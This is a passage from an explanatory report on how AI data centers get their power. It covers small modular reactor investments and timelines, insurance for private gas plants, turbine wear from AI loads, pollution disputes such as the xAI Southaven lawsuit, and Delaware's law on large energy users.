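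A data center with one of these deals therefore still has to wait for a grid connection. The reactor adds to the region's supply, which may ease a shortage in the 2030s, but it doesn't get a new campus running sooner. Gartner's *Solving AI’s Power Problem with Nuclear Energy* (2025) predicted that the first SMR-powered data centers would be running by 2030, fully independent of utility grids. None of the Google, Amazon or Meta projects with a known site fits that description.

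X-energy's first plant, in Seadrift, Texas, will supply electricity and steam to its main customer, the Dow chemical plant next door.

### What the companies are paying for

Companies can put money or their name behind a reactor in four ways, and the risk to them differs a lot:

| Kind of commitment | When the company pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | At once, for shares in the developer | Amazon's stake in X-energy |
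| Prepayment or development funding | Before the plant runs, often in stages | Meta with Oklo and TerraPower; Amazon in Washington and Indiana |
| Power purchase agreement | When the plant delivers | TVA's purchase from Hermes 2 |
| Non-binding plan | Perhaps never | Most of Amazon's 5 GW target |

Google's arrangement is close to a power purchase agreement, but TVA, not Google, buys the electricity. TVA's chief executive, Don Moul, said Google was helping to bear the cost and risk of a first-of-a-kind project, so Google may be paying for more than the attributes.

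Development funding involves actual spending, but it can stop. X-energy warns in its filing that both of its Amazon projects depend on Amazon's funding and that a change in Amazon's priorities could affect both at once. Non-binding plans are even weaker commitments. NANO Nuclear, which is developing a very small reactor, has agreements with data center companies, but Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026) reports that none is binding.

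The phrase "funneling millions" in TechRadar's headline fits spending on reactors better than spending on gas turbines, to which SpaceX alone has committed nearly $3 billion. The largest disclosed SMR investment involving a tech company is X-energy's $500 million round, of which Amazon supplied only part. Amazon and Meta have not announced how much they are paying in development money and prepayments.

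These sums are small compared with the cost of building the reactors. Nuclear Engineering International puts X-energy's four-reactor Texas plant at $2.4 billion, or $7,500 per kilowatt. At that rate, 5 GW would cost $37.5 billion, 75 times the whole financing round. The largest disclosed contribution to the Xe-100 is from taxpayers. The US Department of Energy's share of X-energy's demonstration program is now $2.115 billion, according to a summary of the company's results on the investor site Webull.

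### From permit to first power

Developers in the US usually need two approvals from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A construction permit allows a company to build a plant but not to run it. The company has to apply separately for an operating license, according to the American Public Power Association.

The NRC has been reviewing permits quickly. In September 2026 it granted a construction permit for a 300 MW reactor that TVA plans at Clinch River, Tennessee. Rowe (2026), in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*, called it the first such permit for an SMR. The review took 14 months, four fewer than planned, according to TechSpot's *The US just cleared the Tennessee Valley Authority* (2026). X-energy's Texas plant got its permit on November 9, about 19 months after the application, according to Patel (2026) in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers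 in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR*.

With a permit, the builder can lay the reactor's foundations, install the modules, and test the pumps, pipes and controls without fuel. After the NRC issues an operating license, operators load the fuel, start the chain reaction at very low power, and raise the output in stages. Some of this work can overlap.

Fuel could delay several projects at once. X-energy has contracts with two enrichment companies, Centrus and General Matter, but says that the supply of HALEU enrichment is limited worldwide. It expects to finish its first fuel factory, also in Oak Ridge, by the first half of 2028. Voltgrid News reports that the factory will be able to supply 11 reactors. The Texas plant and the first stage of Cascade together need fuel for eight reactors, and the Indiana plant would bring the total to 20. X-energy would then need its second factory, which the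 NRC has licensed.

Among the projects that Google, Amazon and Meta have backed, only Hermes 2 appears to have reached construction. Kairos is first building Hermes, a smaller test reactor that will not generate electricity, on the same campus. Kairos has asked the NRC to move the construction deadline for Hermes from the end of 2026 to April 2029, though it expects to finish in 2028. It would then have about two years to apply what it learns before Hermes 2 is due, or less if Hermes is delayed further.

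Cascade is much further behind. If Energy Northwest applied for a permit early in 2027, the NRC again took 14 months, and construction and testing took four years, the plant would start in about the spring of 2032. That schedule is optimistic for a design nobody has built before.

A US SMR is therefore unlikely to supply a data center at any useful scale before 2030. If Hermes 2 and one Oklo reactor both started in 2030, they would add 125 MW. That is less than 0.1% of the 183.2 GW that S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) forecasts data centers will need from the grid that year. This forecast is far above S&P Global's 2025 forecast and much closer to the 190 GW that Howden's scenario implies. Until the 2030s, companies that want their own steady supply will mostly have to burn gas.

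### The critics' numbers

Inside Climate News' *Trying to Get Away From Gas Turbines, Data Centers Place Their Hopes* reports that some experts doubt SMRs can break through and suspect the technology is mostly benefiting from a publicity push. Their best evidence is a failed project to build a 462 MW plant in Idaho, planned by the reactor developer NuScale and a Utah-based group of mostly small-town utilities. By January 2023, before construction had started, the plant's estimated cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or from about $11,500 to $20,100 per kilowatt.

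The target price of the project's electricity rose from $58 to $89 per MWh, even with a federal subsidy of about $30. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners cancelled the project that November. X-energy, another developer, had called off a plan to go public the month before, partly because of trouble in the SMR market, and later laid off staff, according to *Xe 100*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Three years later, NuScale has arranged for the manufacturer Doosan to make parts for its first module but is still preparing for potential orders, according to Jones (2026) in *What NuScale Power (SMR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

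The $2.4 billion estimate for X-energy's Texas plant also looks too low. Nuclear News' *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department agreed this summer to add $1 billion to its share. The department's demonstration program normally pays no more than half of a project's costs. If that limit still holds, the whole project costs at least $4.2 billion, or about $13,200 per kilowatt. This overstates the cost of the reactors alone, because the total includes money for X-energy's fuel factory.

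Schedules have slipped too. *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, from the American Nuclear Society (ANS), reports that in 2020 the Energy Department wanted X-energy's and TerraPower's first reactors running within seven years. With a year left, both have construction permits but neither has an operating license. Dow first expected the Texas plant by the end of this decade, then early in the next, according to ANS's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*.

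### The developers' reply

Kairos accepts that construction is the main problem. A 2017 Energy Department analysis also found that construction drove the costs of water reactors more than the technology did. Kairos has therefore been practicing on a series of full-size models without nuclear fuel before it builds Hermes and Hermes 2. It makes many components itself, and it has tested precast shielding walls that workers can assemble without grout. X-energy has hired Fluor for both its Texas and Cascade projects so that the second can use lessons from the first.

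At the Hermes 2 groundbreaking, Google's Amanda Peterson Corio called factory-based manufacturing "a proven path toward lower-cost, cleaner power", in a statement published by Kairos Power. But Kairos's chief executive, Mike Laufer, told the audience that nobody had yet proved new nuclear technology could deliver affordable power. Laufer's account is more accurate, since no company has yet built a series of these reactors.

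AI companies can also pay more than small-town utilities. For a rough estimate, suppose a plant's owners must recover 8% of its construction cost each year, the plant runs 90% of the time, and fuel and staff cost $30 per MWh. At a construction cost of $7,500 per kilowatt, the electricity would cost about $106 per MWh. At $13,200, it would cost about $164, roughly what data centers pay for on-site gas power. Amazon or Meta might accept a price that ended the Utah group's project, although they would also pay delivery charges for power from the grid.

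That willingness to pay matters most for the first few units, which should be the most expensive. *Utilities eye small modular nuclear reactors for reliability as hyperscalers drive demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that tech companies are among the earliest adopters, while utilities still have to decide where to put reactors and how to recover the cost. If AI companies paid for enough early reactors, utilities could buy later ones for less. So far, Amazon has agreed to help fund the early development of two plants whose initial plans include 16 reactors, but no decision has been made to build either plant.

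## The risks that come with running a private power plant

A data center owner with a private gas plant has to handle its breakdowns, fuel supply and fires, whereas a data center on the grid leaves power generation to a utility. According to Lisay's summary, Howden holds that on-site generation brings new energy risks and that power constraints leave gaps in insurance. The article's keywords include non-damage business interruption, which is insurance for income lost when operations stop without physical damage to insured property.

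The coverage of Howden does not break these risks down any further. Competing brokers do, as do an insurer, a lawyer and several engineers.

### How a private plant can fail

On the grid, many power stations back each other up. The broker Marsh's *Powering the data surge* calls losing that backup a major problem for data centers that run on private plants, because a generator failure can stop the whole data center. Many operators aim for 99.999% uptime, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Marsh adds that many data center owners lack the expertise to spot trouble in a power plant early.

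Spare machines help with short outages, but some parts take a long time to replace. *The data center construction boom*, by the insurer Allianz Commercial, reports waits of up to 80 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that routes and cuts off current, and up to 50 weeks for transformers. At Cleanview's revenue estimate, a 100 MW building would lose about $1 billion during a 50-week wait for a transformer. Marsh and Allianz Commercial both warn about refurbished turbines, which some developers buy to avoid the queue for new ones.

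A gas cut-off is a different problem, because it stops every turbine on the pipeline at once. The share of time a site has full power is roughly:

(share of time gas arrives) × (share of time enough turbines work)

Extra turbines protect a campus when individual machines break down, but they don't help when the gas supply to all of them is cut off. Seven 50 MW turbines would leave a 200 MW campus short of power for 1.7 hours a year if they failed independently. One ten-day gas cut-off every ten years would add an average of 24 hours a year, however many turbines the owner bought. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, wells and gas processing plants froze, and power stations across the state ran short of fuel at the same time.

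Diesel can replace gas for a while, but at 40% efficiency, a campus drawing 200 MW would burn about 300,000 gallons a day, enough to fill more than 30 tanker trucks. A second pipeline helps if it draws on a different main line. A grid connection helps more. Zurich North America's *Data center risks right now* (2026) describes a site that uses the grid as its main supply, with gas turbines and batteries as backup.

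The batteries that steady a plant can also catch fire. If a lithium-ion cell overheats, it can start reactions that produce more heat and set off neighboring cells. This is called thermal runaway, and it is hard to stop. Captive International reports that Brown & Brown lists battery fires among the risks of on-site power, and that insurers now look closely at how owners protect against them.

A late power plant also delays the data center. Gallagher, a broker, describes a data center campus with its own power plant as two construction projects in one in *Powering the Data Center Boom*. Equipment can also be underinsured while it waits to be installed. One Gallagher client had $130 million of equipment in storage, but a construction policy on a major project might cover only $10 million to $20 million of goods stored off site, so Gallagher had to amend the client's policy.

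Permit problems can also delay the fuel supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW Oracle campus that would run on fuel cells. The rejection could contribute to a years-long delay.

Owners of private plants also take on pollution liability, which Brown & Brown includes in its list. A data center with diesel tanks and turbines is responsible for their spills and emissions, just as a utility is at its own power stations. General liability policies usually exclude most pollution claims, so the owner needs separate cover. Gallagher adds wildfires, since people have sued utilities over fires that power equipment started.

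Finally, one event can stop both power and computing. A fire in a shared switch room, for example, could damage servers, cut off their electricity and stop the cooling. Brown & Brown warns of such combined outages, and Allianz Commercial notes that a single event can lead to claims under property, construction, liability and cyber policies at once.

### Damage from the AI load itself

Training an AI model can also wear out the plant that powers it. Because the chips pause together to exchange results, a campus's power demand can rise and fall sharply every few seconds or faster. Malik (2026), in *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, quotes the founder of a generator company as saying that half the load of a one-gigawatt site can switch on and off this way.

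*Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how sudden changes in demand harm a turbine. A turbine and its generator sit on a long steel shaft that twists slightly as it carries power. When demand changes suddenly, the heavy parts along the shaft briefly turn at different speeds, and the shaft twists back and forth. Each shaft has natural frequencies at which it twists back and forth most easily.

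These twists fade slowly, with a time constant of 4 to 30 seconds. A shaft that twists 20 times a second with a time constant of 10 seconds goes through 200 cycles before the motion shrinks to a little over a third of its original size. If the load keeps pushing at that frequency, the twists build up. In the simplest model, a single weight on a spring, they grow to about 600 times the twist that a steady push of the same strength would cause. The shaft would also twist 1.7 million times a day, and steel can crack after that many cycles under a stress it could easily withstand once.

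Hossain and colleagues propose a way to set a safe limit. Engineers calculate how much stress each section of the shaft suffers for every megawatt of swing at a given frequency:

largest safe swing = largest safe stress ÷ stress per megawatt of swing

The weakest section of the shaft sets the limit for the machine, and that limit can vary a lot between machines. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (2026), a modeling study of hydroelectric plants, finds that the risk depends strongly on how quickly the twists fade and how heavy the generator is relative to the turbine.

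Some grid operators want to limit these swings. The Texas operator has proposed barring large loads from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. If half of a 200 MW campus switched on and off, the swing would be 100 MW, ten times the proposed limit. Hossain and colleagues point out that utilities have not given a solid justification for their numbers. An off-grid campus has no grid operator to impose a limit, and its few turbines have to absorb the whole swing unless batteries take some of it.

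Evidence of damage is growing, but much of it is anecdotal. Malik interviewed more than three dozen power experts, and almost all of them said the strain was evident. Several said cranks had broken off small gas engines. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data center reliability, and others said operators had sometimes replaced batteries after months or even weeks. The report of cracked turbines at xAI's Memphis site comes from one unnamed person. Chaudhuri has heard of generator shafts snapping, including one in a generator of at least 50 MW, according to skybrian's *AI data center turbines, backlogged for years, are suffering early deaths*, a set of extracts from an investors.com article.

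Several of these sources have a commercial interest in the problem. Tesla, which helped pay for the study by Hossain and colleagues, makes batteries that smooth out power demand, and some of the people Malik quotes run companies that make similar equipment. Still, it is well established that twisting oscillations can break shafts. They did so at the Mohave power station in 1970 and 1971, although the cause there was an interaction with the transmission line. Nobody has published figures on how often AI loads break generators.

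Operators can reduce the swings in power demand by having idle chips run dummy calculations, but this wastes electricity. Batteries waste much less, but replacing them costs money.

### What each policy pays for

A property policy pays to repair or replace things after sudden physical damage from events such as a fire. It often includes business interruption cover, which pays for income lost during the repairs and usually ends when they should be complete. Wilde (2026), a lawyer, warns in *Data Center Insurance Boom May Obscure Claims' Difficulty* that customers who have moved their work elsewhere may not come back, so the owner can keep losing money long after the cover ends.

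Equipment breakdown cover pays when a machine fails from an internal cause, which many property policies exclude. Insurers generally do not pay for gradual wear, so they could dispute claims for damage from AI loads, such as a shaft that cracks after a year of training runs.

Delay-in-start-up cover pays for lost income when damage during construction makes a project open late. It normally doesn't pay when a turbine is late because the factory is busy, or when engineers need more time. Malik reports that power for a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas will arrive in 2028 instead of 2027 because the developers allowed extra time to meet Microsoft's reliability requirement. A standard policy would probably pay nothing for that kind of delay. But insurers do pay for some power problems. Allianz Commercial's examples of losses between €50 million and €100 million include a start-up delay caused by power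 disturbances.

Contingent business interruption cover pays when damage at a supplier's site stops the customer's operations. Wilde says insurers often give it a low limit or restrictive conditions. Gallagher lists outages at an outside utility or generator among the gaps it sees in existing insurance.

These policies usually require physical damage somewhere. *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy* (Wood, 2026) discusses the same problem for data center outages in general. Non-damage business interruption cover is meant to insure against losses without such damage. The buyer and insurer agree on which events count, how long an outage must last before payments start, and the most the insurer will pay.

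### An invented case: ten days without gas

Suppose a 200 MW campus has its own turbines, one gas pipeline and no grid connection. A regulator orders the pipeline company to shut the line for a safety inspection. The inspectors find no damage, but the campus stands idle for ten days.

At $11 million of revenue per megawatt a year, the campus loses about $6 million a day, or $60 million in total. An insurer would subtract the cost of the gas the campus did not burn, but that is less than $0.2 million a day, so this example ignores it. The owner has bought five kinds of cover, and the non-damage policy has a three-day waiting period and a $25 million limit:

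| Cover | What has to happen | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Property, with business interruption | Damage at the campus | $0 |
| Equipment breakdown | A machine fails | $0 |
| Delay in start-up | Damage delays the opening | $0 |
| Contingent business interruption | Damage at the gas supplier | $0 |
| Non-damage business interruption | An event named in the policy, here a fuel cut-off | $25 million |

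The first three days cost the owner $18 million. The other seven cost $42 million, of which the insurer pays $25 million. The owner therefore bears $35 million of the loss, plus any penalties it owes customers. Without the non-damage policy, it would bear all $60 million.

If the pipeline had exploded and left the campus idle for the same ten days, the contingent cover could have paid instead, up to its own limit. The non-damage policy might then have paid nothing, because the pipeline had been damaged.

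If another company owns the turbines, as Williams does at Meta's New Albany site, the power contract might require that company to pay for outages. Many contracts excuse suppliers from paying for outages caused by events beyond their control, which could include a pipeline closure. Marsh advises owners to settle in advance who is liable.

### Nuclear accidents have their own system

Reactors would bring different insurance problems, though the SMR projects with known sites would mostly supply the public grid. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the rules for compensating the public after a US nuclear accident. The owner of a large reactor buys $500 million of liability insurance per site. If claims exceed that, the owners of all large US reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available for claims to roughly $16 billion. The act caps liability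 at that total, and Congress would decide how to handle any further claims.

Long-standing rules exclude reactors under 100 MW, such as those Kairos, X-energy and Oklo are developing, from the shared fund. Their owners buy a smaller amount of insurance, and the federal government covers up to $500 million more. TerraPower's 345 MW design is large enough for the full system.

Owners also need property insurance to pay for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The usual federal minimum is $1.06 billion per site, or as much as the market offers if that is less. The broker WTW's *Powering AI data centers* (2025) says owners must buy the amount of nuclear cover regulators require, whatever the size of the project. Such a fixed requirement would cost a small plant more per megawatt than a large one.

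Standard property policies exclude damage from nuclear reactions and radioactive contamination. One accident could contaminate thousands of properties, and an insurer might have to pay claims on all of them at once. Serious accidents are also so rare that insurers have little data for setting prices. The industry instead pools nuclear risks in specialist insurers, so each company knows the most it could lose.

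A data center next to a leaking reactor would therefore have to claim against the reactor's owner rather than its own property insurer. If the reactor shut down for repairs, Price-Anderson would pay nothing for the lost computing, because no radioactive release had harmed anyone. The data center would need non-damage or contingent cover, as it would with a gas plant. Gallagher regards nuclear risks as relatively well defined because of Price-Anderson, but the act does not cover ordinary shutdowns like this one.

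### The brokers and the outside evidence

Howden and its competitors broadly agree about on-site power, though they stress different points:

| Broker | Main concern | What it offers or advises |
|---|---|---|
| Howden | New energy risks and gaps in cover | A five-step review, and limits of up to $5 billion |
| Marsh | No grid to fall back on, unfamiliar machines, inexperienced owners | Contracts that say who pays for outages |
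| Gallagher | Outages without damage, late power, shared points of failure | Risk advice before the owner buys land |
| Brown & Brown | Few insurers understand both data centers and power plants | Programs that combine several insurance markets |

Brown & Brown's *Powering the Future of Digital Infrastructure* calls the choice of power supply one of the most consequential risk decisions an owner makes. All four companies earn money by selling insurance and advice, so their agreement is weak evidence that the risks are large. Insurers also have an interest in the market, as Swiss Re (2026) expects the construction and operation of AI data centers to generate about $91 billion in premiums by 2030.

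Claims are better evidence because insurers have to pay them. Allianz Commercial analyzed 221 data center claims worth about €677 million. Fire accounted for 59% of the losses and natural catastrophes for 12%, according to Digital Insurance's *80% of new data centers face heightened catastrophe risk*. Power failure ranked fourth, behind deliberate acts such as crime and cyberattacks, so it caused at most 12% of the losses.

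On these figures, fire is a greater concern for an owner than power failure, but the claims cover data centers in general, few of which have run on private plants for long. The claims also exclude uninsured losses. If most policies pay only after physical damage, the ten-day gas cut-off in the example might never appear in the data.

Off-grid sites have had outages recently. Axios reports that an off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, and that backup diesel generators kept it running. It was probably the 132 MW facility described in Cleanview's *Vantage VA2*, the first in the state to run entirely off the grid, though there are plans to connect it later. Several turbines are very unlikely to fail at once by chance, so the failures probably had a common cause.

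Axios also reports that a campus for OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time. Problems with both power and cooling equipment caused the outages, so they are not clear evidence against private generation. An unnamed person involved in financing data centers told Malik that some were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days of downtime a year. That figure rests on a single account and does not separate off-grid sites from the rest.

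### How much insurance owners can and should buy

Owners may be unable to insure everything, even if they want to. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a very large campus may be uninsured. S&P Global's *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* predicts that the gap will persist because insurers can risk only a limited amount of money on one site. Howden's maximum advertised limit of $5 billion would cover about 28% of Epoch AI's $17.8 billion estimate for Meta's New Albany data center.

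Owners usually handle this by buying layers of cover from many insurers. One company might pay the first part of a loss, and others the parts above it. Wilde warns that the policies may use different wording, which can turn one large claim into a dispute with several insurers.

Insurance conditions are better for ordinary data centers. Lockton's *Data Centre Market Update* (2026) reports that new insurers are entering the market and competing on price. Brown & Brown finds that sites with their own power plants face higher prices and stricter terms, and sometimes have less cover available.

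An owner can also buy too much insurance. If a $20 billion campus has five $4 billion buildings, far enough apart that a fire could not spread between them, a $5 billion property policy would cover the worst likely fire. Insuring the other $15 billion would add little protection. Gallagher recommends insuring against realistic losses instead of the total value of a site. Policies can also overlap, for example if the property and equipment breakdown policies both cover a transformer.

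The right insurance limit depends on the location, because a tornado could hit several buildings, and on the power supply. If all five buildings share one gas plant, a fire there might destroy only a few hundred million dollars of equipment but shut down the whole campus for a year. The owner may then need less property cover than the campus's value suggests, but much more cover for lost income.

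## Objections over pollution, power bills and local consent

Insurance can cover a private power plant's costs to its owner, but the plant also affects people with no financial stake in it. Critics say on-site gas plants add to climate change, pollute nearby neighborhoods, and sometimes start running before residents have had a say. They also blame data centers for higher electricity bills. Private plants may offset some of that increase, but they move more of the pollution close to homes.

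### Carbon emissions

BloombergNEF estimates that if developers built and ran every gas plant announced for a US data center, the added emissions would equal 10% of what the US power sector emitted in 2025. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a foundation that campaigns against fossil fuels, commissioned the research.

BloombergNEF also puts the plants' total emissions at the equivalent of 345 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. That would be more than a fifth of the US power sector's emissions, which are roughly 1.5 billion tons. The 10% figure may be lower because it subtracts what the grid would have emitted to supply the same electricity. Both numbers are upper limits, since some of the announced plants will never be built.

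A private plant can be dirtier or cleaner than the grid, depending on the machine. A simple-cycle turbine with 40% efficiency, the kind that developers in a hurry tend to choose, emits about 450 kg of carbon dioxide per MWh. A combined-cycle plant with 60% efficiency emits about 300 kg. The US grid averages roughly 350 kg, but that slightly understates the emissions from connecting a new data center to the grid, because the added demand often makes existing gas and coal plants run more.

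BloombergNEF is more worried that developers will keep running plants that many of them now call temporary, because that may be cheaper than switching to the grid. Most of the cost of on-site power is equipment. Once an owner has paid for that, running the plant costs about $44 per MWh ($34 for fuel and perhaps $10 for maintenance), while grid power costs up to $82. For a steady 100 MW, staying on gas could save up to about $33 million a year.

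The shortage of turbines makes this less likely, since an owner could sell used machines for a good price. But a site can keep burning gas after the temporary turbines are gone, as SpaceXAI plans to do in Southaven.

### What turbines emit and when they need a permit

The flame in a gas turbine is hot enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. In sunlight, these help form smog, which irritates the lungs. Turbines also emit fine particles, and gas that burns incompletely leaves formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, and carbon monoxide. Owners can remove most of the nitrogen oxides by adding ammonia to the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst, but this equipment costs money and takes time to install.

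In areas that meet federal air standards, a new plant of this kind generally needs a major construction permit if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The owner must then use the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment before construction starts.

Different rules apply to vehicles and many portable engines. Their manufacturers must meet emission standards, but the owner doesn't need a permit for each place the engine runs. That makes sense for a generator that moves between building sites. Critics object when a company parks dozens of turbines on trailers beside a data center and treats them as portable engines, because the neighbors get a power station without a public review.

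Permitting can also cause long delays for developers. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the computing company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey. Nebius has a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power in nine stages, and seven of them depend on that plant.

Residents also complain about noise. Cleanview reports that some people near the Vantage data center in Virginia live a few hundred feet from turbines that run at all hours, and they compare the sound to jet engines. Neighbors of the Southaven plant have filed a proposed class action over noise. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

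### The xAI dispute

The dispute began at xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI ran at least 35 turbines there without the necessary permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), a digest of press reports. The county health department later gave the company a permit for 15.

The current lawsuit is about the Southaven plant. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there would not need permits. Stan (2026) explains in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

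The civil rights group NAACP sued over pollution from xAI's data center in April 2026. It alleges that at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, from Tom's Hardware, gives more than 5,000 tons in its headline, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde. The higher figure may include turbines that xAI added later. At the complaint's rate of about 3.4 tons per megawatt, the 1,775 MW on site by July could emit around 6,000 tons a year. All of these figures are allegations about what the plant could emit, not measurements.

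In June the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side and end it. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and revealed that the military had used Grok, xAI's AI model, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war. On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own. *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that an appeals court had refused to pause the case.

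On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan. xAI had argued that it relied on the regulator's advice. Brown accepted that the regulator had told the company its position, but Stan notes that she did not consider the court bound by that position. She also rejected the argument that the Constitution bars private groups from bringing suits like this one. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, calls these suits an "essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to act.

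The case can now go forward, but the court has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total could reach $1.2 billion. At Cleanview's revenue estimate, a 495 MW data center could bring in $5 billion to $6 billion that year, so a company might decide to risk a fine. An order to shut down the turbines would be a stronger deterrent. In May, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the pollution while the case continues.

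The ruling on mobile sources matters to other developers, even though it applies Mississippi's plan and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It suggests that putting turbines on wheels and having a regulator's assurance may not protect a large plant from a lawsuit.

### Who pays for the grid

When a utility builds lines for a data center, it often recovers part of the cost from all its customers. In a *Nature Energy* study, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated the infrastructure costs linked to data center growth in four US grids and how much of them data centers paid. Arshad reports that data centers paid $3.12 billion of $8.25 billion in 2025, or 38%, which left $5.13 billion for others to pay.

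Feng and You also estimated that data centers raised the wholesale prices utilities pay for electricity by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025 and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up about 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6% to 10% if the utility passed all of it on. The costs fell hardest on lower-income and rural households.

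Any estimate like this depends on what prices would have been without the data centers, which nobody can observe. The two price figures also come from areas with unusually large effects, so they don't represent national averages.

Supporters of self-supply, including some utilities, reply that a data center with its own plant spares other customers these costs. An official at a Delaware electric cooperative told News From The States that he would require a large data center to generate its own power or buy it from another supplier, to protect existing members from a price spike. The largest data center proposed in northern Delaware could use 1.2 GW, more than twice what the cooperative delivers at its peak.

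The reply works well for a site that never connects to the grid, because the utility builds nothing for it. The site still competes with utilities for gas and turbines, however. Other customers may also miss out, because a large grid customer that pays its full share helps cover the cost of existing lines.

It works less well for a site that wants the grid as backup. Suppose a 200 MW campus runs on its own turbines but wants the utility to be able to supply all 200 MW when they fail. The utility has to keep lines and power stations available, at an assumed cost of $20 million a year. If it recovers that cost through a charge on each MWh, the result depends on how much the campus uses:

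| | Campus always on the grid | Campus on the grid 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity taken from the grid | 1,752,000 MWh | 35,040 MWh |
| Campus pays, at $11.42 per MWh | $20 million | $0.4 million |
| Other customers pay | $0 | $19.6 million |

The utility can fix this by charging for the capacity the campus reserves instead of for the electricity it uses. The campus would then pay $20 million in both cases.

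Prices are harder to use to protect other customers in an emergency. In a freeze like the one in Texas in 2021, a campus that lost its gas supply would ask for its full backup power just when the grid had the least to spare. The utility can fully protect other customers only if it can refuse that request, but the possibility of refusal makes the backup much less valuable to the campus.

### Delaware's law

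On August 26, 2026, Delaware Governor Matt Meyer signed a law requiring large energy users to bring their own generation. One of its sponsors called Delaware the first state to pass such a requirement, according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026). The law generally applies to sites that draw at least 75 MW steadily or 100 MW at any moment, with a lower threshold of 30 MW for some facilities, according to BillTrack50's *DE HB445* (2026).

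The bill changed before it passed. The official summary of the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 445* (2026) describes a requirement to produce renewable energy within the state, rising to 100% of a site's use by its tenth year. Marble's *Delaware General Assembly roundup* (2026) reports that the version lawmakers passed also accepts electricity from nearby states. Only part of the electricity has to be renewable, in line with a state standard that reaches 40% in 2035, and nuclear power counts toward that share. At least a quarter of a site's backup power must also be renewable.

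The law therefore does not require a data center to have a plant that feeds the site directly. A data center could open in 2028, draw on the grid for years, and meet the rule in 2038 with power from a gas plant and a wind farm in Pennsylvania. It would still need a grid connection, and its demand could raise prices in the meantime. Marble cites an independent analysis that found the data centers proposed in Delaware could raise wholesale prices by as much as 80%.

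A companion law, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Substitute 1 for House Bill 233* (2026), requires utilities to create a separate class of rates for large users and charge them, wherever possible, for the lines, studies and reserve capacity they make necessary. Utilities have 180 days, until February 2027, to apply for the new rates.

This should prevent most of the cost shift in the backup example. The law also lets utilities cut off large users first in an emergency, but a site can avoid this by building new generation in the state. If its gas supply then failed in a cold snap, it might draw on the grid when everyone else does, with no duty to disconnect first. How serious this gap is will depend on the rules regulators write.

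Delaware's business chamber and trade unions warned that the state's data center legislation would hurt its economy, according to Spotlight Delaware. The state's Public Advocate, Jameson Tweedie, supported the legislation because a shortage of power plants could drastically raise prices.

Ireland expects data centers to provide generation, and developers there must match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy. Many US regions have no such condition, so BloombergNEF expects developers to invest in new gas plants that feed the grid. Ohio Power asks large customers to commit money before it connects them. Its list of planned projects shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, so other customers are less likely to pay for lines to data centers that never open.

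### Congress and the ballot box

A bipartisan bill in Congress would speed up federal permits and make AI companies pay their grid costs. Opponents fear it would accelerate the data center boom and lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land, according to *Data Center Impact Hotly Contested in Federal Permitting Fight* (Lavelle, 2026). Delaware's two senators, both Democrats, disagree about what is probably the same bill. *Delaware senators split on bill to speed up power plant construction* (Marble, 2026) describes it as a way to fast-track power plants and transmission lines.

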